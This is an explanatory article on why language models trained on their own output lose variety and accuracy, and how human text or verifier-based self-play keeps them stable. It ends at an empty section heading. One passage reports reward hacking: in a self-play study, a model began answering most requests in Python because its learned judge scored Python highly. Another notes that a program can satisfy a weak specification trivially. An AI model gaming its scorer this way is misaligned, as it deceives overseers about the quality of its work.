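# Human-written text or contact with the world: what keeps self-trained AI models stable

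## How a model trained on its own output degrades

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. Training adjusts the model's internal values, called weights, until the texts in some collection become likely. People once wrote nearly all of the training text. Developers now also use synthetic data, meaning text, tasks and answers that a model produced, partly because human text is finite and partly because a model can produce exercises in any quantity. In a self-training loop, developers train a model on data that it or its predecessors produced, then repeat the process with the resulting model.

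A model can lose quality or variety over repeated rounds of training on synthetic data. This loss is usually called model collapse, and a 2024 study in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the term famous. Yet other training loops, in which a program checks the answers, have made models better at reasoning about code and mathematics. Researchers disagree about why the outcomes differ. Some credit human-written text, some credit contact with a reality the model does not control, and others think any information from outside the loop is enough. Understanding how and why models degrade helps in judging between these explanations.

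### One round of the loop

In each round of self-training, a model generates material, some process selects from it, and the developer trains the next model on what remains. In the simplest loops, there is no selection, and the next model is trained on everything.

Self-play is more elaborate and has two roles. A proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them, though often a single model plays both roles under different prompts. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a version in which the solver attempts each task several times and a verifier marks each attempt right or wrong. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a model's output. Here it is either a program that runs Python code or the compiler for Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The proposer's reward then depends on the solver's success rate. Under a common rule, the reward is one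 minus that rate for tasks that the solver sometimes completes and sometimes fails, which favours tasks at the edge of the solver's ability.

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes selection from scoring, which are easy to confuse. The gate determines which generated items may enter the training data. The reward is a score that determines how training on the admitted items changes the model. In the main experiment, the proposer writes a short Python function with an input, and the solver predicts what the function prints. An executor, the program that runs code and returns its true output, runs the function twice. The gate rejects the function if it crashes or prints something different the second time.

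The reward comes afterwards and need not involve the executor. It can reward the solver for matching the true output, or it can be a self-consistency reward, which depends on agreement with the model's own other answers. With a self-consistency reward, the solver answers sixteen times, and each answer's reward is the share of the sixteen that match it. Twelve identical answers receive 0.75 each, whether they are right or wrong. So a loop can have a gate that checks against the truth and a reward that doesn't, or the reverse, and saying only that a system "uses a verifier" doesn't specify which. Some systems use one check for both jobs. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a self-play method for long tasks, a validity check discards malformed or uncheckable tasks before the solver trains on them, and the proposer gets no reward for them.

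### A table of word frequencies

The basic damage occurs even in a very simple model. Suppose the model is only a table of words and their frequencies. Each round, it generates M = 100 words at random according to those frequencies, and the developer replaces the table with one built only from those 100 words. Nothing is filtered, and the words are counted perfectly.

A word with a frequency of 1% turns up once on average in a round of a hundred draws. But each draw misses it with probability 0.99, so all hundred miss it with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The new table then lists the word at zero, and the model never produces it again. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the general formula for this probability, (1 − p)^M for a word of frequency p in M draws, and points out that the word's expected frequency does not change. In the 63% of cases where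 the 1% word survives, its frequency averages about 1.6%. Sampling is not biased against rare words, but their frequencies drift at random and cannot recover once they reach zero.

Variety can be measured as the probability that two words picked at random from the table differ, which equals 1 minus the sum of the squared frequencies. Two picks from the new table land on the same one of the hundred samples with probability 1/M, in which case they match. Otherwise they land on two separate samples, which differ as often as two picks from the old table would. Expected variety is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/M each round. About 37% of it is left after 100 rounds, and less than 1% after 500. Eventually the table holds only one word, an end state that *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse. Each word's chance of being the one left equals its frequency at the start.

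Population geneticists have long used the same mathematics to describe how genetic drift removes rare gene variants from small, isolated populations. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applies the formulas to lineages of AI models, and Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested them on real prose. Le trained a model on 30,000 words and punctuation marks of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* to predict each word from the two before it, then retrained it for twelve rounds only on its own samples, and did the same with *Moby-Dick*. About four in five of the rarer words disappeared. A forecast computed from word counts alone, with no fitted parameters, stayed within three percentage points of the measured loss at every round. By the end, the Darwin model was producing strings such as "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i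 hybrids, kept."

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out that developers of large models pay for one run, and in a single run variety vanishes with probability one. An average over many such runs is the wrong measure because it hides this loss: the 1% word keeps its 1% share on average.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that total collapse in the frequency-table model takes longer when each round has more samples. With roughly a quadrillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text, they estimate that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing it. Total collapse is therefore not a near-term worry, but rare items can still vanish. A word expected once in a batch has a 37% chance of being absent, whether the batch holds a hundred words or a trillion. For a word expected ten times, the chance is about one in 22,000. More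 data shifts the risk to rarer items, but much of what people want from a model is rare, such as information about an obscure side effect or a minor language.

### What real models add

The table's only source of error is finite sampling. Real models have at least two more, which *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) credits Shumailov and colleagues with identifying. One is limited capacity, when a model is too small or too rigid to represent its training data. The other is imperfect optimisation, when training stops short of the best fit available. Either can speed up or slow the loss of variety. Gilestro found that networks generating sequences spread probability onto items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than the table would but also preserved spurious items. An image model lost variety faster than the table would, going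 from thirty kinds of handwritten digit to one within fifteen rounds.

Le's results show a similar spread. A small network that writes letter by letter misspelled most rare words in its first round, and by the sixth its training text held 4% of the original coverage. OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, kept 59% of its rare words after ten rounds, compared with the 33% expected from pure sampling. Le restarted OPT-125m each round from its pre-experiment weights, and it probably kept more words because those weights stored vocabulary that never passed through the loop.

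Developers also choose a sampling temperature, T. Before drawing a word, the software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. T = 1 changes nothing. T = 0.5 squares the probabilities, so two words at 90% and 10%, odds of nine to one, come out at 81 to one. If a perfect copy of the model is trained on that output and sampled at the same setting, the odds become 6,561 to one. People use low temperature because it makes single answers more dependable, but when models are repeatedly trained on their own output, it removes rare options far faster than chance does. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, give the same warning about decoding rules that allow only the few most likely words.

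Some of the damage in published experiments may come from a software fault. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) examined vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. With a fixed random seed, it can give every request in a batch the same random draws and repeat those draws each round, so phrases that chance favored in one round become even more common in the next. Without the repeated draws, the five models they tested drifted slowly, much as theory predicts. They also found signs of the fault in data released with one peer-reviewed collapse study. Reports of repeated phrases within ten rounds deserve some suspicion until someone has checked the seeds.

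### Replacing old data or keeping it

In the cases described so far, each round's data replaced the last. Developers rarely work that way, and adding each round's output to a growing pool that still contains the original data gives very different results. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch, round after round, on a collection of simple children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose when synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. The larger pool explains only part of the difference, because models trained on purely synthetic datasets that grew to the same size still got worse, though more slowly.

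The same team proved this difference for linear regression, where each round fits a linear formula to noisy outputs of the previous one. Let c be the error after a single fit to real data. With replacement, the error after n rounds is c × n. With accumulation, it is c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c. Round i supplies only 1/i of the pool, and because the error is squared, its noise adds only c/i² to the total.

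*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes an intermediate scheme that adds synthetic data to a fixed real dataset. It works if the synthetic share stays small. In another, the pool of data keeps growing and each developer trains on a sample of it. Schaeffer and colleagues think this is the realistic case. Error appears to level off under this scheme, though they knew of no proof.

Accumulation has limits. In Le's experiment it preserved every rare word, but the models' perplexity on human text (a standard measure of prediction error) still rose to 1.3 to 1.4 times its starting value. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw an image model gradually stop drawing glasses on faces. In *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) proved that even with accumulation, sampling below a temperature (T) of 1 drives a sufficiently accurate model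 toward a single output in the long run, while sampling above it leads toward uniform noise. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no such decline at T = 0.3. The two results are compatible because the experiment ran for a handful of rounds and the theorem concerns infinitely many, but the theorem means that accumulation guarantees less than the regression proof suggests.

This remedy also depends on keeping the original data in the pool, because once a model has lost part of that data, nobody can reconstruct that part from the model. From here on, "outside information" means anything entering the loop that cannot be computed from the model's current state, and this includes the retained data.

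### Stable in which respect

Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some concern a model's error on real data, others concern how its outputs are distributed, and one concerns how quickly extra data improves the model. Researchers using different definitions can therefore disagree about the same result. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same curve as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, since error had stopped rising.

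Four kinds of stability matter when a model trains on its own output. The first is task accuracy, the share of problems the model gets right. The second is variety, the range of outputs it still produces. The third is language, which is stable if people can still read it. The fourth is the model's values, meaning what it favours, refuses and treats as important.

A self-trained model can degrade in one respect without degrading in another. Three of the models that Liu and Han followed became incoherent while their diversity scores stayed high. Le tried a filter that favoured samples with rare words. On Darwin, it kept 56% of the rare words instead of 20%, but prediction of human text got worse faster because the filter also kept the errors around those words. A solver that always returns the same correct proof is still accurate but has lost its variety. Checking what a Python function prints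 has no bearing on a model's values.

### What can come in from outside

Human text is the richest outside signal because it carries facts, style and attitudes together. Human judgments carry less information per item, because a person picks the better of two answers but writes neither. Formal checkers, such as the Lean compiler or a Python executor, give exact answers to narrow questions. Simulators compute the consequences of rules someone wrote, and are as good as those rules. Sensors provide measurements. Learned judges, which are models trained to score other models' output, are the doubtful source. They add only what they learned in training that the model lacks, so a model grading itself adds nothing new.

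Checkers, simulators and sensors all provide world grounding, meaning they tie training to a result the model does not determine. Any of these signals can be used to filter the model's outputs or to reward them, and human text or measurements can also be added directly to the training data.

A small amount of original text can preserve much of a model's variety. In the earlier example of the table of a hundred words, if one word drawn from the original text is added each round, then by Gilestro's formula variety settles at about two thirds of its original level instead of falling to zero. Adding ten words each round keeps it at 95%, and these figures barely change if the model's own contribution grows from a hundred samples to a million. For some kinds of model, there is a proof that one outside data point can be enough. Keeping a particular rare word takes more text. If a word makes up 1%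 of the original text, ten words drawn from that text each round have less than a 10% chance of including it, and a hundred have about a 63% chance.

None of this establishes what kind of outside information a loop needs. Experiments usually find that adding human text to a failing loop slows or stops the decline. Le describes such fresh data as text "written by people about the world", which differs from model output in two ways. The author is human, with human vocabulary and concerns, and the author, or someone the author relied on, had been in contact with the subject. Darwin, for example, had handled the pigeons he wrote about. Synthetic text in these experiments usually lacks both properties, and it also comes from inside the loop. All three positions therefore predict that adding human text will help.

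The theory doesn't settle whether human authorship or contact with the world keeps a model stable, because "real data" in the equations is any distribution that stays fixed while the model changes, whatever its source. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, provided the chain behind it draws only on stable sources. In the best-known accumulation experiment, Gerstgrasser and colleagues used children's stories generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the real data. This synthetic text kept the loop stable, at least when success was measured by predicting more stories of the same kind. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had learned from human writing, so the stories still derived indirectly from human text. Separating the two explanations requires data that has one property without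 the other, such as people's writing about things they never observed, or a model's reports of real measurements.

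## The case for human-written text

The oldest answer is that a self-training loop needs a steady supply of human-written text. One reason is that automated checkers can verify few kinds of answers. A Python executor or the Lean compiler can't check how a regional dialect forms its past tense, what a tenant can do when the heating fails, or how patients describe a rare side effect. People have written about all of these, mostly for their own purposes. Developers can collect this writing without knowing in advance which parts will matter, but someone has to build a checker for each new kind of question.

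Rare material is also the first thing a loop loses, as the table of word frequencies showed. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, add that rare events often concern marginalised groups, so forgetting them makes a model less fair. On this view, models also need a supply of new human-written text, because some of what they will need to know hasn't happened yet. Neither samples from a model trained in March nor an archive of old text can reveal who wins an election in May.

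Shumailov and colleagues conclude that where rare cases matter, "one needs access to real human-produced data". By the end of the paper, however, they ask only for "further data not generated by LLMs" (large language models). Readings from a weather station would meet this looser requirement, even though no human wrote them. The experiments behind the human-text position have the same ambiguity.

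### The founding experiments

The language experiment in the *Nature* paper used OPT-125m, the small Meta model that Le later reused, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Training on the articles cut the model's perplexity on unseen articles from 115 to 34. The team then had the model write the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block of the articles, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for nine generations, with five runs per condition.

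Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when the team kept none of the original articles, but the damage was minor when they put a random 10% of the original data into every round. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Later generations lost variety, producing more of the text that the first model rated as highly probable, and also picked up errors, producing more strings that the first model would never have produced.

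The well-known contrast between runs with no original data and runs with 10% does not isolate the effect of the original data, because the runs with 10% also made ten passes through the data instead of five. The models also generated text by beam search, which tracks the five most probable continuations and favours common phrasing, much as a low sampling temperature does. Some of the loss therefore probably comes from how the text was generated.

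In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) directly tested the effect of fresh data on image generators trained on photographs of faces and on handwritten digits. They first ran a loop in which each model trained only on its predecessors' images, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. When they sampled more conservatively, giving up variety for quality, the digits stayed legible, but the models produced little more than one version of each.

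When they then kept the full set of original photographs in every generation, quality and variety still fell, but more slowly. The decline stopped when each generation received new real images. Error then settled at a level that depended on the amounts of real and synthetic data, even if the first model was poor. The team concluded that without enough fresh real data in each generation, quality or variety must keep falling.

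This is good evidence for fresh data, but the face photographs came from cameras and had no author in the way an article does. The team also defined "synthetic" as AI-generated and excluded images computed by physics simulations. Their results therefore fit a need for contact with the world at least as well as a need for human authorship.

The accumulation experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, described in the previous section, weaken the argument that models need fresh human text but support keeping the original text. Their regression analysis also shows that generating more text is no substitute for keeping old data. If the dataset grows each round but consists entirely of the latest model's output, error after n rounds is c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which reaches about 5.2c after 100 rounds and has no upper limit. Accumulation caps the error at about 1.64c.

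The same pattern appeared outside language. A generator of drug-molecule shapes got markedly worse in its first round on synthetic data and then changed little, while accumulation held its error roughly level for eight rounds. An image model trained on 200,000 photographs of faces eventually produced only a single face when synthetic images replaced the real ones. With accumulation, it kept most of its variety, though its error rose slowly. The molecule data was not human-written text, and GPT models wrote the "real" stories in the language experiment, so these results support keeping the original data, whatever its origin.

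### Bigger models and lost facts

The early language results came from tiny models and might not apply to larger ones. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with the 7-billion- and 13-billion-weight versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models whose original training text is public. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens, either unprompted or prompted with a short snippet of its original training text, and then trained on that output.

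Both models got worse under every condition. The smaller one's average score on six standard tests fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the larger one's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Perplexity on the original training text also ended higher. To rule out a fault in the training settings, the team ran one round with a billion tokens from the curated collection that OLMo's developers had used for later training. The smaller model's average rose to 60.6, and the larger one's stayed at 65.3.

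These losses are small, and the scores showed nothing as severe as the jackrabbit example. But the decline was consistent, and filtering didn't prevent it. The team sorted the smaller model's output by perplexity and trained on the lowest, middle or highest third, but none of the resulting models beat the untouched model. The filter used the model's own probabilities, so it added no outside information.

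Diversity scores for the generated text had no consistent relation to test results, which doesn't fit neatly with the idea that variety is lost first. Quality seemed to explain the results better. When GPT-4o compared the smaller model's unprompted text with the original training text, it chose the original 86% of the time in the first round and 98% in the third. However, the diversity score measured the average similarity between texts, so it could easily miss the loss of a few thousand obscure facts.

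In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether models lose facts. They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on Wikipedia excerpts, and replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the excerpts with the previous model's writing. After each round they measured its accuracy on five subjects, including US history and world religions. With only synthetic text, accuracy fell within a few rounds and the output then turned to gibberish. When they replaced only some of the excerpts, the answers stayed well formed but more of them became wrong.

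One question, based on a passage about Hernando Cortés, was what had motivated the Spanish in the Americas. The original model assigned a probability of 0.999 to the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory. By the sixth round with 25% synthetic text, the model assigned 0.936 to a wrong answer, "escaping oppression at home", and its output included the claim that the text explicitly stated this. A reader judging by fluency or confidence would have missed the error.

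The experiment used one small model and had no run on purely human text, so ordinary forgetting under repeated fine-tuning may explain part of the loss. Another result complicates the case for human text. Keisha and colleagues kept the shares of human and synthetic text the same but switched from text that did not cover the test subject, world religions, to Wikipedia excerpts related to it. Accuracy on that subject then fell by about 0.05 percentage points per round instead of 0.84.

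### How much of the mix should be real

If real data keeps a self-training loop stable, developers need to know how much weight to give it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* derives the exact weight for simple statistical models. In each round, the developer has n new real data points and m synthetic points from the previous model, and has discarded all older real data. Let k = n/m, and let w be the weight on the real points.

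Suppose the task is to estimate an average. The real points contribute w² times their own sampling error. The synthetic points contribute (1 − w)² times the sum of their sampling error and the error already in the previous model. In the long run each round's error equals the last one's, and solving for it gives

(w² + (1 − w)²k) / (2w − w²),

measured relative to the error from using the new real points alone. The best weight is w = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2, and at that weight the relative error happens to equal w too. With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, w is about 0.62, the reciprocal of the golden ratio.

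| Synthetic points per real point | Weight on real data if simply pooled | Relative error if pooled | Best weight on real data, and relative error at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 62% |
| 10 | 9% | 52% | 27% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% | 10% |

Simple pooling does little harm when there are equal amounts of real and synthetic data, but a great deal when synthetic data dominates. Synthetic data helps in this setting only because it carries some information from earlier real data that the developer threw away. A developer who had kept all the real data would do better still.

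The formula assumes that the model's samples are unbiased. Alemohammad and colleagues simulated a similar setting and also found that unbiased synthetic data always seemed to help. But when they sampled conservatively, as developers usually do, synthetic data became harmful above a certain amount, and the tolerable ratio of synthetic to real data shrank as the amount of real data grew.

Synthetic text comes in different kinds. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tests rephrased web pages and model-generated textbooks separately, mixing each with natural web text in various proportions for a single round of training. A rephrased page has a machine's wording but can keep what a person reported, so a single figure for the share of synthetic text combines texts with very different links to human writing.

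### What "human" means on the current web

Giving real data extra weight requires knowing which data is real. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on 490,000 English-language web pages from January 2021 to July 2026. In the latest sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

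The higher figure is more relevant to fresh data but less certain. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, so the figure is based on at most about 1,500 pages, and Pew Research Center notes that these aren't a random subset of the web. Pew also cites a separate study of newly published websites, by Dolezal and colleagues, that arrived at 35% by a different method.

The detector is more reliable for estimating totals than for classifying single pages. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them presumably by mistake. It agreed with a stronger commercial detector on 96% of pages, but most pages are clearly human-written, and two detectors would often agree on those by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who filtered the web with it would discard some human-written pages and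 keep some machine-written ones.

Choosing trusted sites reduces the amount of AI-written text in training data, but it also narrows the range of human writing. In early 2026, about 9% of .com pages showed signs of AI authorship, compared with about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. But universities and governments publish little of the human writing that is valuable here, such as tenants' complaints and patients' accounts of side effects.

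The label is also becoming less clear. Bestvater and colleagues counted pages that a model had substantially edited together with pages it had written. If a nurse describes an incident on a ward and a chatbot tidies the prose, the page would probably count as AI-written even though it reports something that happened. Someone else could rewrite a chatbot's mistaken account of the same hospital in their own words, and that page may pass as human-written. A developer who wants information about the world should prefer the nurse's page, but a filter for human authorship would tend to select the mistaken one.

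Careful filtering by one developer may not be enough either, because models also train on web text generated by other developers' models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* shows that one unstable source anywhere in the chain can make a model collapse.

### The dispute over collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues object that the alarm about synthetic data conflates several different problems. Their example is an earlier version of the Shumailov paper, which defines collapse as first losing rare cases and later blurring distinct kinds of data together, but proves that if someone repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous bell curve, the expected distance from the original grows without limit. This unlimited growth comes from the curve's centre drifting at random. The curve also gets narrower, which corresponds to losing rare cases, but this adds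 only a bounded amount to the distance.

The language experiment in that version raises a similar problem. Perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This does not count as collapse under several of the eight definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, but Shumailov and colleagues called it collapse because later models generated strings that the first model would never have generated.

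They also object that many of the frightening results come from replacing all earlier data each round, when in practice "the entire internet is not deleted" after a model finishes training. They expect real developers to add new human-written and AI-generated data to the old and to get better at filtering. Under those conditions, they predict that average error will neither jump catastrophically nor grow without limit. They also note that the leading developers already hold large collections of data from before chatbots, so nobody needs to make a special effort to preserve one.

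This argument is persuasive against the most dramatic predictions, and it applies to the OLMo-2 study too, since no developer would train a model only on a billion tokens of its raw output. Nakamura and colleagues also use "collapse" for a drop of one or two points, which few readers would guess from the word. But Schaeffer and colleagues concede that they expect models to lose rare real data, which is the claim the human-text position most depends on, though they say nobody knows how much or how fast. Their point about old collections doesn't apply to new events.

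Few papers answer them directly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* accepts that definitions of collapse conflict and proposes one that applies to a single training run rather than to an average over many. An earlier paper, *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), disputes how to read a plateau. If error levels off above that of the first model, it considers the damage mitigated but not prevented. This fairly describes the accumulation results for images, and a developer may reasonably care more about how high the error levels off than about whether it would eventually grow without limit. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* observed in late 2025 that the field still had no general definition.

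### Comparing human text with raw output

Almost all of these experiments compare original data with unfiltered model output. Nakamura and colleagues did filter the output, but only by the model's own probabilities. Unlike raw output, human text has a human author, a link to its subject and an origin outside the loop, and often somebody has also checked it. Wikipedia's editors, for instance, ask for sources. An experiment that removes Wikipedia articles removes all of these properties together, so the damage can't be attributed to any one of them.

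Photographs and molecules had the same protective effect in these loops as Wikipedia articles, which is hard to explain if human authorship is what matters. To isolate the effect of authorship, an experimenter would have to keep the content fixed and change only who worded it, or check the machine's text as the human text had been checked. The founding studies did neither. Later studies have reported that checked synthetic data outperformed human data on some tasks.

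The argument from breadth still holds despite this criticism because it requires only that most rare facts and new events are recorded in people's writing. It doesn't depend on authorship itself, so it would hold even if a machine could reword every page without harm.

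## The case for contact with the world

A Wikipedia article usually passes on what somebody learned from contact with its subject. On the second view of self-training, that contact keeps a self-trained model stable, and the text is only a way of conveying what was learned. A developer could then do without human examples, as long as something the model can't influence determines whether its answers are right. It wouldn't matter who wrote the questions or the training data.

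If this is correct, a model that trains itself without human examples should still improve if its output is checked against a real outcome, even though models trained on their own raw output got worse. The AI laboratory DeepMind tried something close to this with board games in 2017.

### Board games from the rules alone

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained on no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how it started from random weights, given only the rules.

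A single neural network takes a board position and produces a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program looks ahead 1,600 times along possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network favours. The share of visits each move receives gives a second and usually better set of probabilities, π. The program draws its move from π, plays both sides to the end and scores the final board by the rules, which gives the true result z. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

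(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty for large weights. The first term moves the estimate towards what actually happened, and the second moves the network's choices towards those of the search.

Much of this is ordinary self-training, since the network imitates moves that it helped to choose. But the rules determine each game's result and also govern the look-ahead, which usually makes the imitated moves stronger than those the network would choose without it.

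Training lasted three days and 4.9 million games, and playing strength rose smoothly throughout. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0.

The team also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves from records of human games. This network was stronger at first. It remained better at predicting professionals' moves and was also better at predicting who had won their games. Yet within a day the self-taught player was beating it.

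That network learned only by imitating people, without self-play, so AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison. It used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but added human games and hand-built features, and it had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. The match shows that a training loop can get well past the best human play without human games. It doesn't prove that human games do harm, because differences in training time may explain some of the margin.

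Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours, though generating the games took 5,000 specialised chips. In a hundred-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also found all twelve of the openings that people play most often the way people had, by playing chess and seeing who won, without being given anyone's account of them.

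### Tasks written by the model

Board games have fixed rules and a fixed goal. For *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) wanted an environment that was as dependable but more open-ended, and chose Python. One language model both proposes and solves the tasks. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. The three task types differ in which of these parts is hidden.

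Suppose the program sorts a list and returns the middle element, the input is [3, 1, 2], and the output is 2. In a deduction task, the solver gets the program and the input and predicts the output. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input. Several inputs may work, so the executor runs the program on the solver's input and checks that it returns 2. In an induction task, the solver gets some input–output pairs with a short description and writes the program. The executor then tests this program on pairs the solver wasn't given, so a program that merely lists the known answers fails.

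In each round, the proposer reads a few earlier tasks from a store and writes a new program and input, which it is told to make different from those tasks. The executor applies the two-run gate described earlier and also rejects programs that return nothing or call a forbidden module. If the program passes, its actual output completes the task, which is added to the store. For induction tasks, the proposer takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a description, and the executor supplies the outputs. The solver then attempts the tasks. The team supplied only one example at the start, a function that returns its input unchanged.

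The rewards need no human judgment. The proposer receives the usual self-play reward, which is 1 − s for a solver success rate of s, or 0 when s is exactly 0 or 1. With eight attempts, a task solved once earns the proposer 0.875 and a task solved seven times earns it 0.125. An impossible task earns nothing, so the proposer has no incentive to pose one. The solver receives 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a badly formatted one. Before updating the model, the software compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type, so that rewards on hard types aren't measured against those on easy ones.

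Zhao and colleagues tested the models on human-written coding and competition mathematics problems. The models had not trained on human-written problems of either kind. The table gives average scores for two 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and for rival systems that started from the same versions but trained on problems selected by people.

| Starting model | Further training | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
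|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero, no selected problems | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 selected mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero, no selected problems | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 selected coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

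Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model beat the best earlier one by 1.8 points, 50.4 against 48.6, but the two models had different starting points. Among models trained from plain Qwen2.5-7B, human-selected problems gave the better result. Together, these results suggest that the model's own tasks were about as useful as tasks people had chosen. The rival systems also learned from automatically scored answers, so the comparison gives some evidence about whether people need to write the tasks but doesn't test whether a loop can work without the scoring.

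Task variety mattered more than training the proposer. The overall score for plain Qwen2.5-7B fell from 46.8 to 45.4 when the team prompted the proposer without training it, to 43.8 when they stopped showing it earlier tasks, and to 43.3 when they used only deduction tasks.

### Proofs in place of tests

Running a program shows what it does on one input. Developers usually judge whether a program is correct in general by running it on a handful of test inputs, but it can pass them all and still be wrong on others. In a self-training loop, such a program earns a reward, and its errors enter the next round of training.

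Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) close this gap in *Propose, Solve, Verify* with Verus, a tool that proves properties of programs written in Rust. The proposer writes a specification, which states what inputs are allowed and what must be true of the output. The solver writes a program and the supporting steps of a proof, and Verus accepts the program only if the specification holds for every allowed input. Verus sometimes rejects a correct program because it can't complete the proof, so the team trained the solver on accepted programs and didn't penalise it for rejected ones. Verus guarantees only what the specification states. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

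The main loop started from 274 specifications derived from human-written problems, but the solver never trained on a human solution. In each round, the solver made ten attempts at every specification. The team kept at most one accepted program per specification and trained the original 3-billion-weight model on these programs. They then labelled each specification easy, medium, hard or impossible by how often the solver had succeeded, showed the proposer twelve labelled examples and asked it for new specifications at a chosen difficulty. Verus rejected about half of the new specifications as invalid, and the rest joined the pool.

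The resulting model solved 65.6% of the original problems on the first attempt. A model trained only on verified answers to those problems, with no new problems, solved 34.5%. On two test sets that neither model had trained on, the first model scored 25.3% and 16.2%, while the second scored 11.0% on both.

This loop kept all its earlier problems and restarted from the original weights every round. Both practices slow decay by themselves, so the better evidence for the verifier comes from a version without it, which trained on every answer the solver gave, right or wrong. First-attempt success fell to 31.8% on the original problems and to 11.3% and 7.8% on the two test sets. These scores are about the same as, or worse than, those of the model that never saw a new problem, so training on thousands of extra exercises didn't help without the verifier.

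Additional rounds also helped, whereas they did damage in the loops that trained on raw output. The model reached 21.0% when the proposer wrote 1,000 new problems in a single batch, and 42.3% when it wrote the same number in five batches with training in between. However, slow damage could easily go unnoticed over only five rounds.

Self-training can go wrong when the model's responses have no exact check. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote its own instructions and followed them, and a learned judge scored the responses. Some runs degenerated into nonsense. With one judge, the model began answering most requests in Python, whether or not they called for code, because that judge gave Python high scores.

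The team stabilized the loop by prompting the original model to rate the quality of each exchange and using that rating as a second score. The trained model then won 40.6% of comparisons with the original. Ties were possible, so an evenly matched model would have won a third. Ordinary training on an existing set of instructions gave 40.9%. The loop therefore improved the model without an executor, which counts against the view that only contact with the world will work. But GPT-4o judged those comparisons, and a solver trained to score well with one model may score well with another for the same reasons.

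### Self-play results from 2026

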